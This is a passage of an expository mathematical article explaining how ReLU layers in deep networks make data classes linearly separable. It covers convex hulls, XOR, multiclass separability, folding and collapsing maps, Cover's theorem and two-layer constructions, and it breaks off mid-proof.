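# Data disentangling by deep neural networks: how layers make classes linearly separable

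## What it means to separate classes linearly and to disentangle them

To disentangle a dataset is to map it so that flat boundaries can separate its classes when they could not do so before. The dataset consists of points in $\mathbb{R}^d$, the space of $d$ coordinates, each with a class label. For example, a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point with 784 coordinates, and its label might be the digit it shows. Practitioners used to map the data with hand-designed features or with kernel methods, which work implicitly in a much larger space. Deep neural networks are now the main tool, as *Relocation of compact sets in $\mathbb{R}^n$ by diffeomorphisms and linear separability* (2026) notes. Training may fail to find a suitable network even if one exists, and a network it does find may separate the training points but fail on new ones. Studying either problem requires a definition of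 successful separation, and the literature uses several.

### Hyperplanes, linear classifiers and layers

A hyperplane is the set of points $x$ that satisfy $w\cdot x+b=0$, where $w$ is a non-zero vector of weights, $b$ is a number called the bias, and $w\cdot x$ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates. A hyperplane is a point in one dimension, a line in two, and an ordinary plane in three (MLweb, *Linear classification*). A linear classifier for two classes computes $g(x)=w\cdot x+b$ and assigns $x$ to a class by the sign of $g(x)$. Two classes are linearly separable if some choice of $w$ and $b$ makes $g$ positive on every point of one class and negative on every point of the other. Duda, Hart and Stork's textbook chapter *Linear Discriminant Functions* shows that $g(x)/\|w\|$ is the signed distance from $x$ to the hyperplane. The margin of a separating hyperplane is its distance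 to the nearest data point.

An affine layer computes many such functions at once. It sends $x$ to $Wx+b$, where each row of the matrix $W$, together with its entry of the vector $b$, defines one $g$. The activation function ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative coordinate with zero, so a number $s$ becomes $\max(0,s)$. An affine layer followed by ReLU is a hidden layer, and each of its output coordinates is a unit. Each unit has its own hyperplane and outputs zero on one side of it and a number proportional to the distance from it on the other. A network is a chain of hidden layers followed by one more affine layer. Its width is the number of units in the widest hidden layer, and its depth is the number of hidden layers.

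Linear separability matters for networks because the final affine layer can only divide its input with hyperplanes. Perfect classification therefore requires the classes to be linearly separable in the output of the last hidden layer, as Ren and Lim (2026) point out in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*.

### The convex-hull test

Two finite classes are linearly separable exactly when their convex hulls have no point in common. The convex hull of a finite set of points is the smallest convex set that contains them, and it consists of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights that sum to one.

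If $g$ is positive on one class and negative on the other, the classes' hulls are disjoint. This is because the value of $g$ at a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of its values at those points, so $g$ is positive on the whole hull of the first class and negative on the whole hull of the second. Conversely, if the hulls are disjoint, there is a closest pair of points, one in each hull, because hulls of finite sets are closed and bounded. The hyperplane that perpendicularly bisects the segment between these points separates the classes.

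The standard example of classes that are not linearly separable is XOR, the "exclusive or" of two binary inputs. One class contains the points $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and the other contains $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Their convex hulls are the two diagonals of the unit square, which cross at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Algebraically, any affine function $g$ satisfies $g(0,0)+g(1,1)=g(0,1)+g(1,0)=2g(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, but a $g$ that separated the classes would make one sum positive and the other negative. One hidden layer is enough to make the classes linearly separable.

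Of the 16 ways to put two labels on the corners of a square, only XOR and its mirror image are not linearly separable. Such failures are much more common in higher dimensions. Only 104 of the 256 labellings of a cube's corners are linearly separable, and only 1,882 of 65,536 in four dimensions. Paul Kirchberger's 1903 theorem shows that if a finite two-class set in the plane is not linearly separable, then neither is some subset of at most four of its points. In $d$ dimensions the number is $d+2$. Apart from degenerate cases on a common line, the four points in the plane either form crossing diagonals, one for each class, as in XOR, or consist of one point inside a triangle of the other class.

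The hull test can fail for infinite sets, although *Exploiting Layerwise Convexity of Rectifier Networks with Sign Constrained Weights* (An, Boussaid and colleagues, 2017) states it for pattern sets in general. For example, the half-plane $y\le 0$ and the region on or above the curve $y=1/x$ for positive $x$ are convex and do not meet, but no line strictly separates them. Any line strictly above the half-plane must be horizontal, and the curve eventually drops below it. The test does hold for finite sets and, more generally, for closed and bounded ones.

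### Three senses for three or more classes

With more than two classes the phrase "linearly separable" has at least three meanings.

- **One-versus-rest.** Each class $c$ has an affine function $g_c$ that is positive on class $c$ and negative on all other classes.
- **Argmax.** Each class $c$ has an affine score $g_c$, and at every data point the score of the point's own class is the highest.
- **Pairwise.** For any two classes, some hyperplane separates them, with no regard to the others.

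Terminology varies between papers. Duda, Hart and Stork use "linearly separable" for the argmax sense and "totally linearly separable" for one-versus-rest. In *Bandit Multiclass Linear Classification*, Beygelzimer, Pál and colleagues (2019) call the argmax sense weak separability and the one-versus-rest sense strong separability. An and colleagues use "linearly separable" for one-versus-rest, as does the definition of disentangling discussed below. Here, "linearly separable" without a qualifier means one-versus-rest.

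Each sense implies the next. If the functions $g_c$ separate one-versus-rest, then $g_c$ is positive at every point of class $c$ and the other functions are negative there, so the same functions serve as argmax scores. If argmax scores exist, the affine function $g_i-g_j$ is positive on class $i$ and negative on class $j$, so it separates the pair. With two classes, all three senses are equivalent.

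With three or more classes, the largest of several linear scores can identify every class correctly even when no hyperplane separates each class from the rest. Suppose three classes lie on a line at $-1$, $0$ and $1$. A hyperplane is then a single point, which cannot separate the class at $0$ from the other two because it lies between them. Yet the largest of the scores $-2x-1$, $0$ and $2x-1$ gives the correct class each time. The scores are $1$, $0$ and $-3$ at $x=-1$; $-1$, $0$ and $-1$ at $x=0$; and $-3$, $0$ and $1$ at $x=1$. Beygelzimer and colleagues give an example in the plane, with three classes in three wedges of 120 degrees, and *Benign Overfitting in Multiclass Classification* (2021) also notes that separating each class from the rest implies separability by linear scores, but not the converse.

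Classes can be pairwise linearly separable without being separable by an argmax of affine scores, as three segments arranged in a pinwheel show. Let class A be the segment from $(1,0)$ to $(0,2)$, class B the segment from $(0,1)$ to $(-2,-2)$, and class C the segment from $(-1,-1)$ to $(2,0)$. No two segments touch, so a line separates each pair. Suppose that argmax scores $g_A$, $g_B$ and $g_C$ also existed. On the vertical axis, $g_A-g_B$ would be positive at $(0,2)$, which is in A, and negative at $(0,1)$, which is in B. An affine function changes at a constant rate along a line, so the difference would still be negative at the origin, giving $g_A<g_B$ there. The same argument along the diagonal, from $(-2,-2)$ in B through $(-1,-1)$ in C, gives $g_B<g_C$ at the origin. Along the horizontal axis, from $(2,0)$ in C through $(1,0)$ in A, it gives $g_C<g_A$. These three inequalities contradict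 each other, so the scores cannot exist. The argument uses only the six endpoints, so those six points alone are a counterexample.

Networks normally classify by the highest score, the rule that *Exact Natarajan Dimension of Homogeneous Multiclass Linear Predictors* (2026) treats as the standard linear predictor for many classes. Perfect accuracy therefore requires only that the last hidden layer be argmax separable. For example, if the last hidden layer has a single unit that outputs $0$, $1$ and $2$ for three classes, the network can classify every input correctly, even though the layer is not linearly separable in the one-versus-rest sense.

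One-versus-rest separability, the stronger sense, makes it easier to learn a classifier. Beygelzimer and colleagues study a learner that finds out only whether each guess was right. For data that are one-versus-rest separable with margin $\gamma$, they give an efficient algorithm whose number of mistakes grows like $K/\gamma^2$ for $K$ classes. Their bound for data that are only argmax-separable is far larger. The method behind that bound is a kind of disentangling, because it uses a nonlinear map to a higher-dimensional space where the data become one-versus-rest separable.

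### The published definitions of disentangling

Huang (2022), in *On a Mechanism Framework of Autoencoders*, complains that the word "disentangle" was used for years without being defined, cites a well-known textbook as one example, and then supplies a definition. The idea predates that definition, since An, Boussaid and Bennamoun (2015) had already proved in *How Can Deep Rectifier Networks Achieve Linear Separability and Preserve Distances?* that hidden ReLU layers can make two or more sets of patterns linearly separable while roughly preserving distances.

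Huang calls a dataset with several classes linearly separable if each class can be linearly separated from the rest (Definition 8), and says that a network disentangles a dataset if the data are not linearly separable at the input but are at the output layer (Definition 9). Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021), in *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, pose the problem for entire regions of space and require a margin. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, define a "data disentangler" in terms of a statistical model of where the data come from.

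| Source | Data | Condition after the map |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | A finite set with any number of classes, not linearly separable at the input | Each class is linearly separable from the rest |
| Dirksen and colleagues | Two bounded classes, possibly infinite, with every cross-class pair at least $\delta$ apart | One hyperplane separates the classes with margin $\mu>0$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | Single draws from random processes, with each process assigned to a class | The output approximates statistics whose values stay apart across classes |

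Huang's definition is the simplest. It requires no margin and places no condition on points outside the dataset. A network satisfies it by sending all the training points of each class to a single point, as long as no class's point lies in the convex hull of the other classes' points. A network that separates each class from the rest by a very small margin also satisfies it. The definition is therefore useful for asking whether a separating network exists, but not for judging how good that network is. It is also stricter than classification requires, because it demands one-versus-rest separation, while argmax only needs the correct class to have the highest score.

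In the version of Dirksen and colleagues, a network $F$ must admit a unit vector $u$ and an offset $\tau$ such that

$$u\cdot F(x)+\tau\ \ge\ \mu\ \text{ on one class},\qquad u\cdot F(x)+\tau\ \le\ -\mu\ \text{ on the other.}$$

When a hyperplane strictly separates two finite classes, the margin is always positive, because the smallest of finitely many positive distances is positive. Infinite classes may not have a positive margin. For example, the open intervals from $-1$ to $0$ and from $0$ to $1$ lie on opposite sides of $0$, but both contain points arbitrarily close to it. A positive margin $\mu$ helps with learning because all labelled examples drawn from the two classes are then at least $\mu$ from the hyperplane. A support vector machine, which looks for the hyperplane with the largest margin, can find a separator from samples, with an error bound on new data that depends on $\mu$.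 Since doubling all the outputs of $F$ also doubles $\mu$, the margin means little on its own, so Dirksen and colleagues also state the radius of a ball that contains the mapped classes.

Their requirement of a gap $\delta$ at the input is necessary because a ReLU network cannot stretch distances by more than some fixed factor $L$. If the mapped classes lie on opposite sides of a hyperplane, each at least $\mu$ from it, then points from different classes are at least $2\mu$ apart, so the original points were at least $2\mu/L$ apart. For bounded classes, a positive distance between them is also enough for some ReLU network to make them linearly separable. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes*, extend the question to unbounded classes under a stronger condition. Finitely many closed convex sets must cover each class, and any two of these sets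 from opposite classes must lie a positive distance apart. Neither paper's definition covers more than two classes or allows classes to touch or overlap, as they would if some images were truly ambiguous.

Zhang and colleagues instead treat each observation as one draw from a random process, just as a photograph of gravel is one sample of what gravel looks like. They assume that the statistics of processes from different classes lie in separate sets, and that a single large draw is enough to estimate these statistics at least approximately. A network is then a data disentangler if it computes this estimate with fixed, known weights. Their worked example is a network for textures.

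Because such a network comes from a model of the data and not from a list of training points, it should work on new observations from the start, which Huang's definition cannot express. However, the formal assumption Zhang and colleagues make does not require that a hyperplane separate the classes. If the statistics of one class formed a ring around those of another, the two sets would be separate, but no hyperplane could split them. The assumption is therefore weaker than the idea that motivates it, neural collapse, a state late in training in which each class contracts towards its own mean and a linear classifier can easily separate the classes. The guarantee also depends on how well the statistical model fits the data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real data may not fit it exactly, and they fine-tune the weights to make up the difference.

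### Why affine layers alone are not enough

A network without ReLU, or any other nonlinear step, never disentangles anything. The proof takes two lines. Affine layers chained together form a single affine map $F(x)=Ax+c$, and if the hyperplane $w\cdot z+b=0$ separates a class from the rest after the map, then

$$w\cdot(Ax+c)+b=(A^{\top}w)\cdot x+(w\cdot c+b)$$

has the same sign at every data point and is an affine function of the input, so a hyperplane already separated that class before the map.

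The same argument applies to argmax scores and pairwise separation, because any affine function can be pulled back in this way. Affine layers cannot create linear separability, whether they add thousands of dimensions or remove them. They can destroy it, because a projection may map one class on top of another. An invertible affine map preserves linear separability, though it may change the margin.

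Huang's Theorem 6 is a special case. It concerns an encoder, a network whose layers get narrower, that keeps all data points distinct. Huang proves that such an encoder cannot disentangle the data if every unit is active on every data point, because each ReLU then passes its input through unchanged. The proof carries the separating hyperplane back one layer at a time and gives weight zero to the coordinates that the narrower layer discarded. The short argument above requires neither narrowing layers nor distinct points. Keeping the points distinct is not enough to disentangle them. At least one ReLU unit must output zero on some data points and a positive number on others. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because disentangling also depends on which units output zero on which points.

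### Separating a sample and separating the classes behind it

Ren and Lim's main example shows that a sample can be linearly separable even when the sets it comes from are not. The sets are two interlocked rings in three-dimensional space. One is the circle of radius 1 around the origin in the horizontal plane. The other is an upright circle of radius 1 that is centred at $(1,0,0)$ and passes through the origin. The origin therefore belongs to the second ring and lies in the convex hull of the first, so no plane can separate the rings. Four points that do not share a plane can be split by a plane in every possible way, so two points picked at random from each ring are almost certainly linearly separable.

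With a few hundred points per ring, the convex hulls of the samples overlap and no line separates them. In high dimensions, much larger samples can remain separable. When $d$ is large and points in general position in $d$ dimensions are labeled by coin flips, a separating hyperplane almost certainly exists if the number of points is well below $2d$, and almost certainly does not if it is well above. For points with 784 coordinates, this threshold is 1,568, so a thousand of them would almost certainly be separable even with random labels. Their linear separability is therefore weak evidence that the labels are related to the geometry. The same is true of a thousand training images in a hidden layer with several thousand units.

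A map that separates two whole classes also separates every sample from them, including samples not yet collected. The definition of Dirksen and colleagues therefore bears on new data, while Huang's does not. Dirksen and colleagues contrast their setting with memorisation, in which a large enough random network makes any finite set of points linearly separable, even with arbitrary labels, if points with different labels are some minimum distance apart. The size of the margin hardly matters for memorisation, but for infinite classes it governs how well a classifier learned from samples will generalise. An impossibility result for whole classes need not hold for finite samples. For example, a proof that some network cannot separate two whole rings does not show that it must fail on fifty points from each.

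### The other meaning of "disentangled"

Much of the literature on representation learning uses "disentangled" in a different sense, to describe a representation in which each factor of variation in the data has its own coordinate. For pictures of a chair, one coordinate might encode the viewing angle, another the size and a third the colour, so changing the colour would not affect the other two coordinates. This definition need not involve class labels.

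Linear separability of classes and disentanglement of factors are independent properties. Suppose that objects are red or blue and round or square, and that a representation records colour in one coordinate and shape in the other. The factors are then fully disentangled. But if one class consists of the red round and blue square objects and the other class of the rest, the data form the XOR pattern, and no line separates the classes. Conversely, a network that maps every image to one of a few fixed points, one for each class, can make the classes linearly separable while destroying all information about angle, size and colour. Rotating the coordinate axes cannot affect linear separability, because a rotation is an invertible affine map, but it generally mixes the coordinates, so that each factor no longer has its own.

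## What one nonlinear layer does to the data

Since affine maps cannot create linear separability, a ReLU network can create it only by setting negative coordinates to zero. The effect depends on where the affine map has put the points. A layer can cut space into pieces, collapse a piece, fold one part of space over another, or lift the data into dimensions they did not occupy. Most layers do several of these at once.

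### Cutting

A unit is "on" where its output is positive and "off" where it is zero. The hyperplanes of a layer's units cut the input space into regions. No unit switches on or off within a region, so the layer is affine there. A layer of $m$ units on $d$ inputs makes at most $\sum_{j=0}^{d}\binom{m}{j}$ regions (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014, *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*). Three lines cut the plane into at most $1+3+3=7$ regions. Ten lines make at most 56, far fewer than the 1,024 conceivable on-off patterns of ten units.

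Cutting the input space into regions does not move any points, but it limits what the layer can achieve. All points in one region go through the same affine map, which cannot make inseparable classes linearly separable. The classes must therefore already be linearly separable within each region, and a cut that misses the data does not help with this. Separability within each region is necessary but not sufficient, because the images of different regions can still overlap.

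### XOR with two units

Two parallel cuts are enough for XOR. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, present a solution that follows Goodfellow and colleagues (2016):

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1).$$

| Input | Class | Before ReLU | $(h_1,h_2)$ | $h_1-2h_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | A | $(0,-1)$ | $(0,0)$ | 0 |
| $(0,1)$ | B | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | 1 |
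| $(1,0)$ | B | $(1,0)$ | $(1,0)$ | 1 |
| $(1,1)$ | A | $(2,1)$ | $(2,1)$ | 0 |

The function $h_1-2h_2$ equals 0 on class A and 1 on class B, so the line $h_1-2h_2=\tfrac12$ separates them. This line is $1/(2\sqrt5)$, or about 0.22, from each of the three image points, and no other line has a larger margin.

The affine step merges the two class B points at $(1,0)$ and leaves the data on a straight line with class B in the middle, where no hyperplane can isolate it. The ReLU then changes only one of the eight numbers in the "Before ReLU" column, the $-1$ for the input $(0,0)$. This bends the line at $(1,0)$ and makes the classes separable. Jurafsky and Martin attribute the easy separation to the merging of the class B points, but the merger is not essential, because a slight change to the weights would move the two points apart and leave the classes separable.

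### Collapsing

Setting a coordinate to zero erases any differences between points in that coordinate. In *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*, Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023) analyze a layer with $d$ inputs, $d$ units and an invertible weight matrix. The $d$ hyperplanes where the units switch on or off meet at one point and cut space into $2^d$ sectors, one for each on-off pattern. The layer flattens a sector with $k$ units on into $k$ dimensions, so only the sector where every unit is on keeps all $d$ dimensions. With ten inputs, the other 1,023 sectors each lose at least one dimension.

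In the simplest case, the layer applies ReLU directly to the two coordinates of the plane. It sends both $(3,-1)$ and $(3,-5)$ to $(3,0)$, and it sends the whole quadrant where both coordinates are negative to the origin. This can make classes linearly separable. Let class A be the point $(-1,-1)$ and class B the points $(1,-3)$ and $(-3,1)$. The class A point is the midpoint of the two class B points, so no line separates the classes. The layer moves A to $(0,0)$ and B to $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which the line $h_1+h_2=\tfrac12$ separates.

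The same layer can also make linearly separable classes inseparable. If class A is $(-1,-2)$ and class B is $(-4,-1)$, a line separates them at the input, but the layer maps both to the origin. Later layers cannot separate them because they receive the same input for both points. If two classes have overlapping convex hulls but share no points, a later layer may still separate them.

Exact collisions are rare in finite datasets. If the weights come from a continuous random distribution, two distinct points almost surely collide only if every unit is off at both, since any unit that is on at one point would have to give exactly the same value at the other. Near-collisions, which leave a tiny margin, are more common. But when the classes are whole regions of space, entire line segments collapse at once, and exact collisions are a serious possibility.

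Collapsing also works only from the outside in, because a ReLU can't move a point inside the cloud without also moving every point further out in the same direction. Keup and Helias (2022), in *Origami in N dimensions*, compare the ReLU to a hammer that makes a flat dent in the data. They find that repeated collapsing in two dimensions can straighten a class boundary shaped roughly like a half-circle, but not one shaped like a full circle.

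### Truncation maps

A layer's output lives in different coordinates from its input, which makes the two hard to compare. Chen and Muñoz Ewald (2024), in *Interpretable Global Minima of Deep ReLU Neural Networks on Sequentially Separable Data*, get around this with the truncation map

$$\tau(x)=W^{+}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(Wx+b)-b\big),$$

where $W^{+}$ is the generalised inverse of $W$, which is the ordinary inverse if $W$ has one. The map applies the layer and then undoes its affine part, so the result is again a point in the input space. For an invertible $W$, the layer's output is $W\tau(x)+b$. Invertible affine maps preserve linear separability, so the output is linearly separable exactly when the truncated data are.

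Muñoz Ewald (2025), in *Explicit Neural Network Classifiers for Non-Separable Data*, describes the full action of the map. Let $p$ be the point where the hyperplanes meet, and let $v_1,\dots,v_d$ be the columns of $W^{-1}$. Every input has the form $x=p+\sum_i a_iv_i$, and truncation replaces the negative coefficients $a_i$ with zero. Points with no negative coefficients form the forward cone and stay where they are. Points with no positive coefficients form the backward cone and all move to $p$. All other points move to the boundary of the forward cone. Two points merge exactly when they have the same positive coefficients at the same indices.

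Shrinking a class to a point therefore requires a cone with that class in its backward half and all other classes in its forward half. Chen and Muñoz Ewald build the weights by rotating the cone's axis onto the diagonal direction $(1,\dots,1)$, then squeezing the directions perpendicular to it until the forward half fits where all coordinates are non-negative. The bias is $b=-Wp$. For example, taking $W$ as the identity and $p=(1,1)$ gives a map that raises every coordinate below 1 to 1. It sends $(0,0)$, $(0.5,1)$ and $(1,0.2)$ to $(1,1)$ and leaves $(2,3)$ and $(4,2)$ unchanged.

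If a hyperplane separates a finite class from the rest, a sufficiently wide cone does too, so one layer can shrink any such class. Further layers can shrink the other classes in turn if the data meet a condition called sequential linear separability. But this first construction only shrinks classes that a hyperplane could already separate. Muñoz Ewald shows that a layer can create separability under a weaker condition, which is that one class lies in the backward cone and the other lies anywhere outside it. After truncation, the positive coefficients sum to zero on the first class and to more than zero on the second. The example with $(-1,-1)$ between $(1,-3)$ and $(-3,1)$ meets this condition.

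### Folding

Two units and an addition produce the absolute value:

$$|x|=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The map $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ folds the line at zero, merging each $x$ with $-x$. Only the first term is non-zero for positive $x$, and only the second for negative $x$. If one class is at $-1$ and $1$ and the other is at $0$, the fold sends the first class to $1$ and leaves the second at $0$, so a threshold at $\tfrac12$ separates them. The map $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-c)+\mathrm{ReLU}(c-x)$ folds the line at $c$ instead, merging $c+t$ with $c-t$.

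The ReLU step keeps different inputs distinct here. As Xie (2026) points out in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*, subtracting the second output from the first gives back $x$. Only the addition in the next affine step discards the sign.

A fold helps when the points it brings together belong to the same class. If class A is at $-1$ and class B at $1$, folding at zero puts them at the same point, although they were linearly separable before. If class B is at $1.01$ instead, the fold keeps the classes apart but reduces the margin from 1.005 to 0.005.

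The direction of a fold matters as much as its position. Montúfar and colleagues use the map $(|x_1|,|x_2|)$, which folds all four quadrants of the plane onto one. In a centred version of XOR, with class A at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and class B at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$, this map sends all four points to $(1,1)$, so the classes can no longer be separated. The single fold $|x_1-x_2|$ separates them with half as many units, since it equals 0 on class A and 2 on class B. Folds suit data with a matching symmetry, and later layers can fold the result again.

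### Lifting

Without the addition, the pair $(\mathrm{ReLU}(x),\mathrm{ReLU}(-x))$ maps the line into the plane and bends it into an L. The points $-1$, $0$ and $1$ go to $(0,1)$, $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$, so the line $h_1+h_2=\tfrac12$ now separates the middle point, at the corner, from the other two. Keup and Helias argue that feed-forward networks create separability mainly by bending data into unused dimensions like this, so that interior points become exposed. They call this folding too, although the bend need not lay any points on top of one another. They support their argument with geometric intuition and examples, and acknowledge that a proof would require assumptions about realistic data.

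Suppose one class fills a disc and the other forms a ring around it. No cone in the plane can contain the disc and avoid the ring, because a cone extends to infinity. Muñoz Ewald instead adds a third dimension, with the plane at height zero, and draws a triangle in the plane that contains the disc but no part of the ring. A backward cone from a point $p$ above the plane runs down through the triangle's three corners. It meets the plane in exactly the triangle, so it contains the disc but not the ring. A layer with three units collapses the disc to a point and makes the classes linearly separable. In $d$ dimensions, a simplex with $d+1$ corners replaces the triangle, and the layer needs $d+1$ units.

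For a disc of radius 1 around the origin, one can take three unit vectors $u_1,u_2,u_3$ at angles of 120 degrees and set

$$h_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i\cdot x-1).$$

All three units are zero on the disc. On a ring of radius 3 their sum is always above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.5 on the sum separates the classes. The corresponding $p$ is at height 1 above the centre.

This construction needs a wide gap between the disc and the ring. Any triangle around the disc has a corner at distance 2 or more from the centre, so a ring of radius 1.5 passes through the triangle, and the layer collapses part of the ring onto the disc. Three units can still separate this ring from the disc if they fold the plane instead. With the biases set to zero, $h_1+h_2+h_3$ equals half of $|u_1\cdot x|+|u_2\cdot x|+|u_3\cdot x|$. At distance $r$ from the centre, $h_1+h_2+h_3$ lies between $0.866r$ and $r$, so it separates the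 disc from any ring of radius greater than about 1.155.

In higher dimensions, the gap between the classes must be wider. For a ball inside a full spherical shell in ten dimensions, eleven collapsing units require a shell radius more than 10 times that of the ball. Eleven folding units, arranged symmetrically with zero biases, require a shell radius about 2.3 times that of the ball. Keup and Helias likewise say that $d+1$ units solve the $d$-dimensional problem only approximately. Their trained three-unit layer in the plane correctly classified all of the inner class and 96.8% of the outer class.

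Extra units also make collisions less likely, but ruling them out for every possible input takes many units. Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020), in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, prove that a ReLU layer with fewer than $2d$ units on $d$ input coordinates always merges some inputs. A layer with $2d$ units can avoid this if its weights come in opposite pairs, as in $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Independent Gaussian weights require more units. Xie proves that, as units are added, a wide random layer without biases switches sharply from almost surely merging some inputs to almost surely merging none. The threshold lies between 4 and 7 units per input coordinate, and numerical work puts it near 6.7. For images with 784 pixels, that means 1,568 paired units or about 5,250 random ones. Random layers need more units because at least $d$ units must be on in every direction,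 and although about half are on at any given input, far fewer are on in the worst direction.

A classifier rarely needs a guarantee that a layer is one-to-one on all inputs. Puthawala and colleagues note that a layer that merges some inputs can still be one-to-one on a restricted set. For example, ReLU leaves points unchanged when all their coordinates are positive. Merging points of the same class also does no harm to classification.

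### Cover's theorem

Lifting also helps for a reason that owes nothing to a clever choice of map: in enough dimensions, even random labels are usually separable. Thomas Cover counted the separable labellings in 1965, and Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation. Take $N$ points in $\mathbb{R}^d$ and allow only hyperplanes through the origin. The points are in general position if every subset of at most $d$ of them is linearly independent, which rules out coincidences such as three points in space on one plane through the origin. Of the $2^N$ ways to put two labels on the points, the number that are linearly separable is then

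$$C(N,d)=2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}.$$

The proof adds one point at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first $N$ points. If some separating hyperplane can pass through the new point, a tiny shift puts that point on either side, so the labelling extends in two ways. Otherwise it extends in only one. Forcing the hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so there are $C(N,d-1)$ labellings of the first kind. Therefore

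$$C(N+1,d)=C(N,d)+C(N,d-1),$$

and the formula follows from $C(1,d)=2$.

For four points in the plane, the formula gives $2(1+3)=8$ separable labellings out of 16. A hyperplane with a bias has one more free parameter, so the count becomes $C(N,d+1)$, and general position now means that no hyperplane contains more than $d$ of the points. For four points in the plane, this gives $2(1+3+3)=14$, which is every labelling of a square's corners except XOR and its complement. For eight points in three dimensions, it gives 128, but only 104 labellings of a cube's corners are separable. The cube has fewer because some planes contain four of its corners, so the corners are not in general position, and such points never have more separable labellings than the formula gives.

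When $N=2d$, exactly half of all labellings are separable. The sum then contains the first $d$ of the $2d$ binomial coefficients $\binom{2d-1}{k}$. By symmetry, the other $d$ coefficients have the same total, so the sum is half of $2^{2d-1}$. Doubling it gives $2^{2d-1}$, which is half of the $2^{2d}$ possible labellings. The separable fraction falls abruptly around this point. With $d=100$, it is more than 99.9% for 150 points but less than 0.1% for 250.

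If there are no more points than dimensions, the formula gives $2^N$, so every labelling is separable. Finding that 500 images are separable in a layer with 1,000 units is therefore almost no evidence that the layer has organised them by class. The same result for 60,000 images would be strong evidence, because almost no random labelling of that many points is separable in 1,000 dimensions. A simple control is to shuffle the labels and fit the linear classifier again.

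The number of units can also overstate the number of dimensions that matter. If an affine map places the four XOR points in a 1,000-dimensional space, they still lie on a plane. The ReLUs must bend the data out of that plane before Cover's count for the larger space can apply.

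## Constructions that separate any classes kept apart by a gap

A gap between two classes does not guarantee that a finite ReLU network can separate them. For example, no such network separates the even integers from the odd integers, although the two classes are a distance of 1 apart. A ReLU network with one real input is affine on each of finitely many intervals. At least one of these intervals extends to infinity, and the output can change sign at most once on it, while the integers in it keep alternating between the two classes.

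### An exact criterion for two classes

Liu and Yang prove that a finite ReLU network can separate two classes with a positive margin if and only if the classes meet their convex-cover condition: finitely many closed convex sets cover each class, and any two covering sets from opposite classes lie a positive distance apart. Two hidden layers are enough whenever the condition holds. The even and odd integers fail it because any interval containing two even integers also contains an odd one.

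The condition is necessary because any network that separates the classes with a margin yields such covers. Suppose the final output $h$ is at least $m$ on the class $S^+$ and at most $-m$ on the class $S^-$. The on-off patterns of the units divide the input space into finitely many closed convex regions, and $h$ is affine on each. Within a region, the points with $h\ge m/2$ form a closed convex set, and so do the points with $h\le -m/2$. Over all regions, the first kind of set covers $S^+$ and the second covers $S^-$. Between sets of different kinds, $h$ differs by at least $m$, and a ReLU network stretches distances by at most some factor $L$, so these sets are at least $m/L$ apart.

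The other direction is a construction. Let $C^+_1,\dots,C^+_M$ cover $S^+$, let $C^-_1,\dots,C^-_N$ cover $S^-$, and let $\delta$ be the smallest distance between opposite sets. For each pair, some affine function $\ell_{ij}$ is at most $-\delta/4$ on $C^+_i$ and at least $\delta/4$ on $C^-_j$. The two hidden layers compute

$$z_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\ell_{ij}(x)\big),\qquad q_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\delta}{4}-\sum_{j}z_{ij}\Big).$$

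If $x$ lies in $C^+_i$, then $z_{ij}=0$ for every $j$, so $q_i=\delta/4$. If $x$ lies in $C^-_j$, then $z_{ij}\ge\delta/4$ for every $i$, so all the $q_i$ are zero. The sum of the $q_i$ is therefore at least $\delta/4$ on $S^+$ and zero on $S^-$, so thresholding it at $\delta/8$ separates the classes.

Unit $q_i$ acts as a logical AND over the conditions that $x$ is on the right side of each of the $N$ hyperplanes around $C^+_i$, and the final sum acts as a logical OR over the $q_i$. If one convex set covers $S^+$, the second hidden layer is unnecessary, because the sum of the $z_{1j}$ is already zero on $S^+$ and at least $\delta/4$ on $S^-$.

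Liu and Yang treat two classes, for which the three senses of linear separability coincide. The construction extends to more classes if the covering sets of different classes all lie a positive distance apart. Running it once for each class against the union of the others, with all the units side by side, makes the last hidden layer linearly separable one-versus-rest.

### Eight octants that need two hidden layers

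Two hidden layers are sometimes necessary. Liu and Yang consider the points in three-dimensional space whose coordinates are all at least 1 in absolute value. These points form eight separate regions, one in each octant. A region belongs to $S^+$ if the product of its three coordinate signs is positive and to $S^-$ if it is negative. Neighbouring regions have opposite labels, and the classes are a distance of 2 apart.

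Suppose that a single hidden layer gave a function

$$h(x)=c+\sum_k a_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_k\cdot x+b_k)$$

that is positive on $S^+$ and negative on $S^-$. Far from the origin the biases hardly matter, and $h(rv)/r$ approaches $\sum_k a_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_k\cdot v)$ as $r$ grows. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(t)=(t+|t|)/2$, this limit has the form $q\cdot v+E(v)$, where $E$ takes the same value at $v$ and $-v$.

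Opposite octants have opposite labels, because reversing three signs reverses their product. If $v$ points into a positive octant, then $q\cdot v+E(v)\ge 0$ and $-q\cdot v+E(v)\le 0$, so $q\cdot v\ge|E(v)|$. Similarly, $q\cdot v\le-|E(v)|$ on the negative octants. Each half of each coordinate axis borders both positive and negative octants, so $q\cdot v$ is zero along every axis. Therefore $q=0$, and $E$ is zero too.

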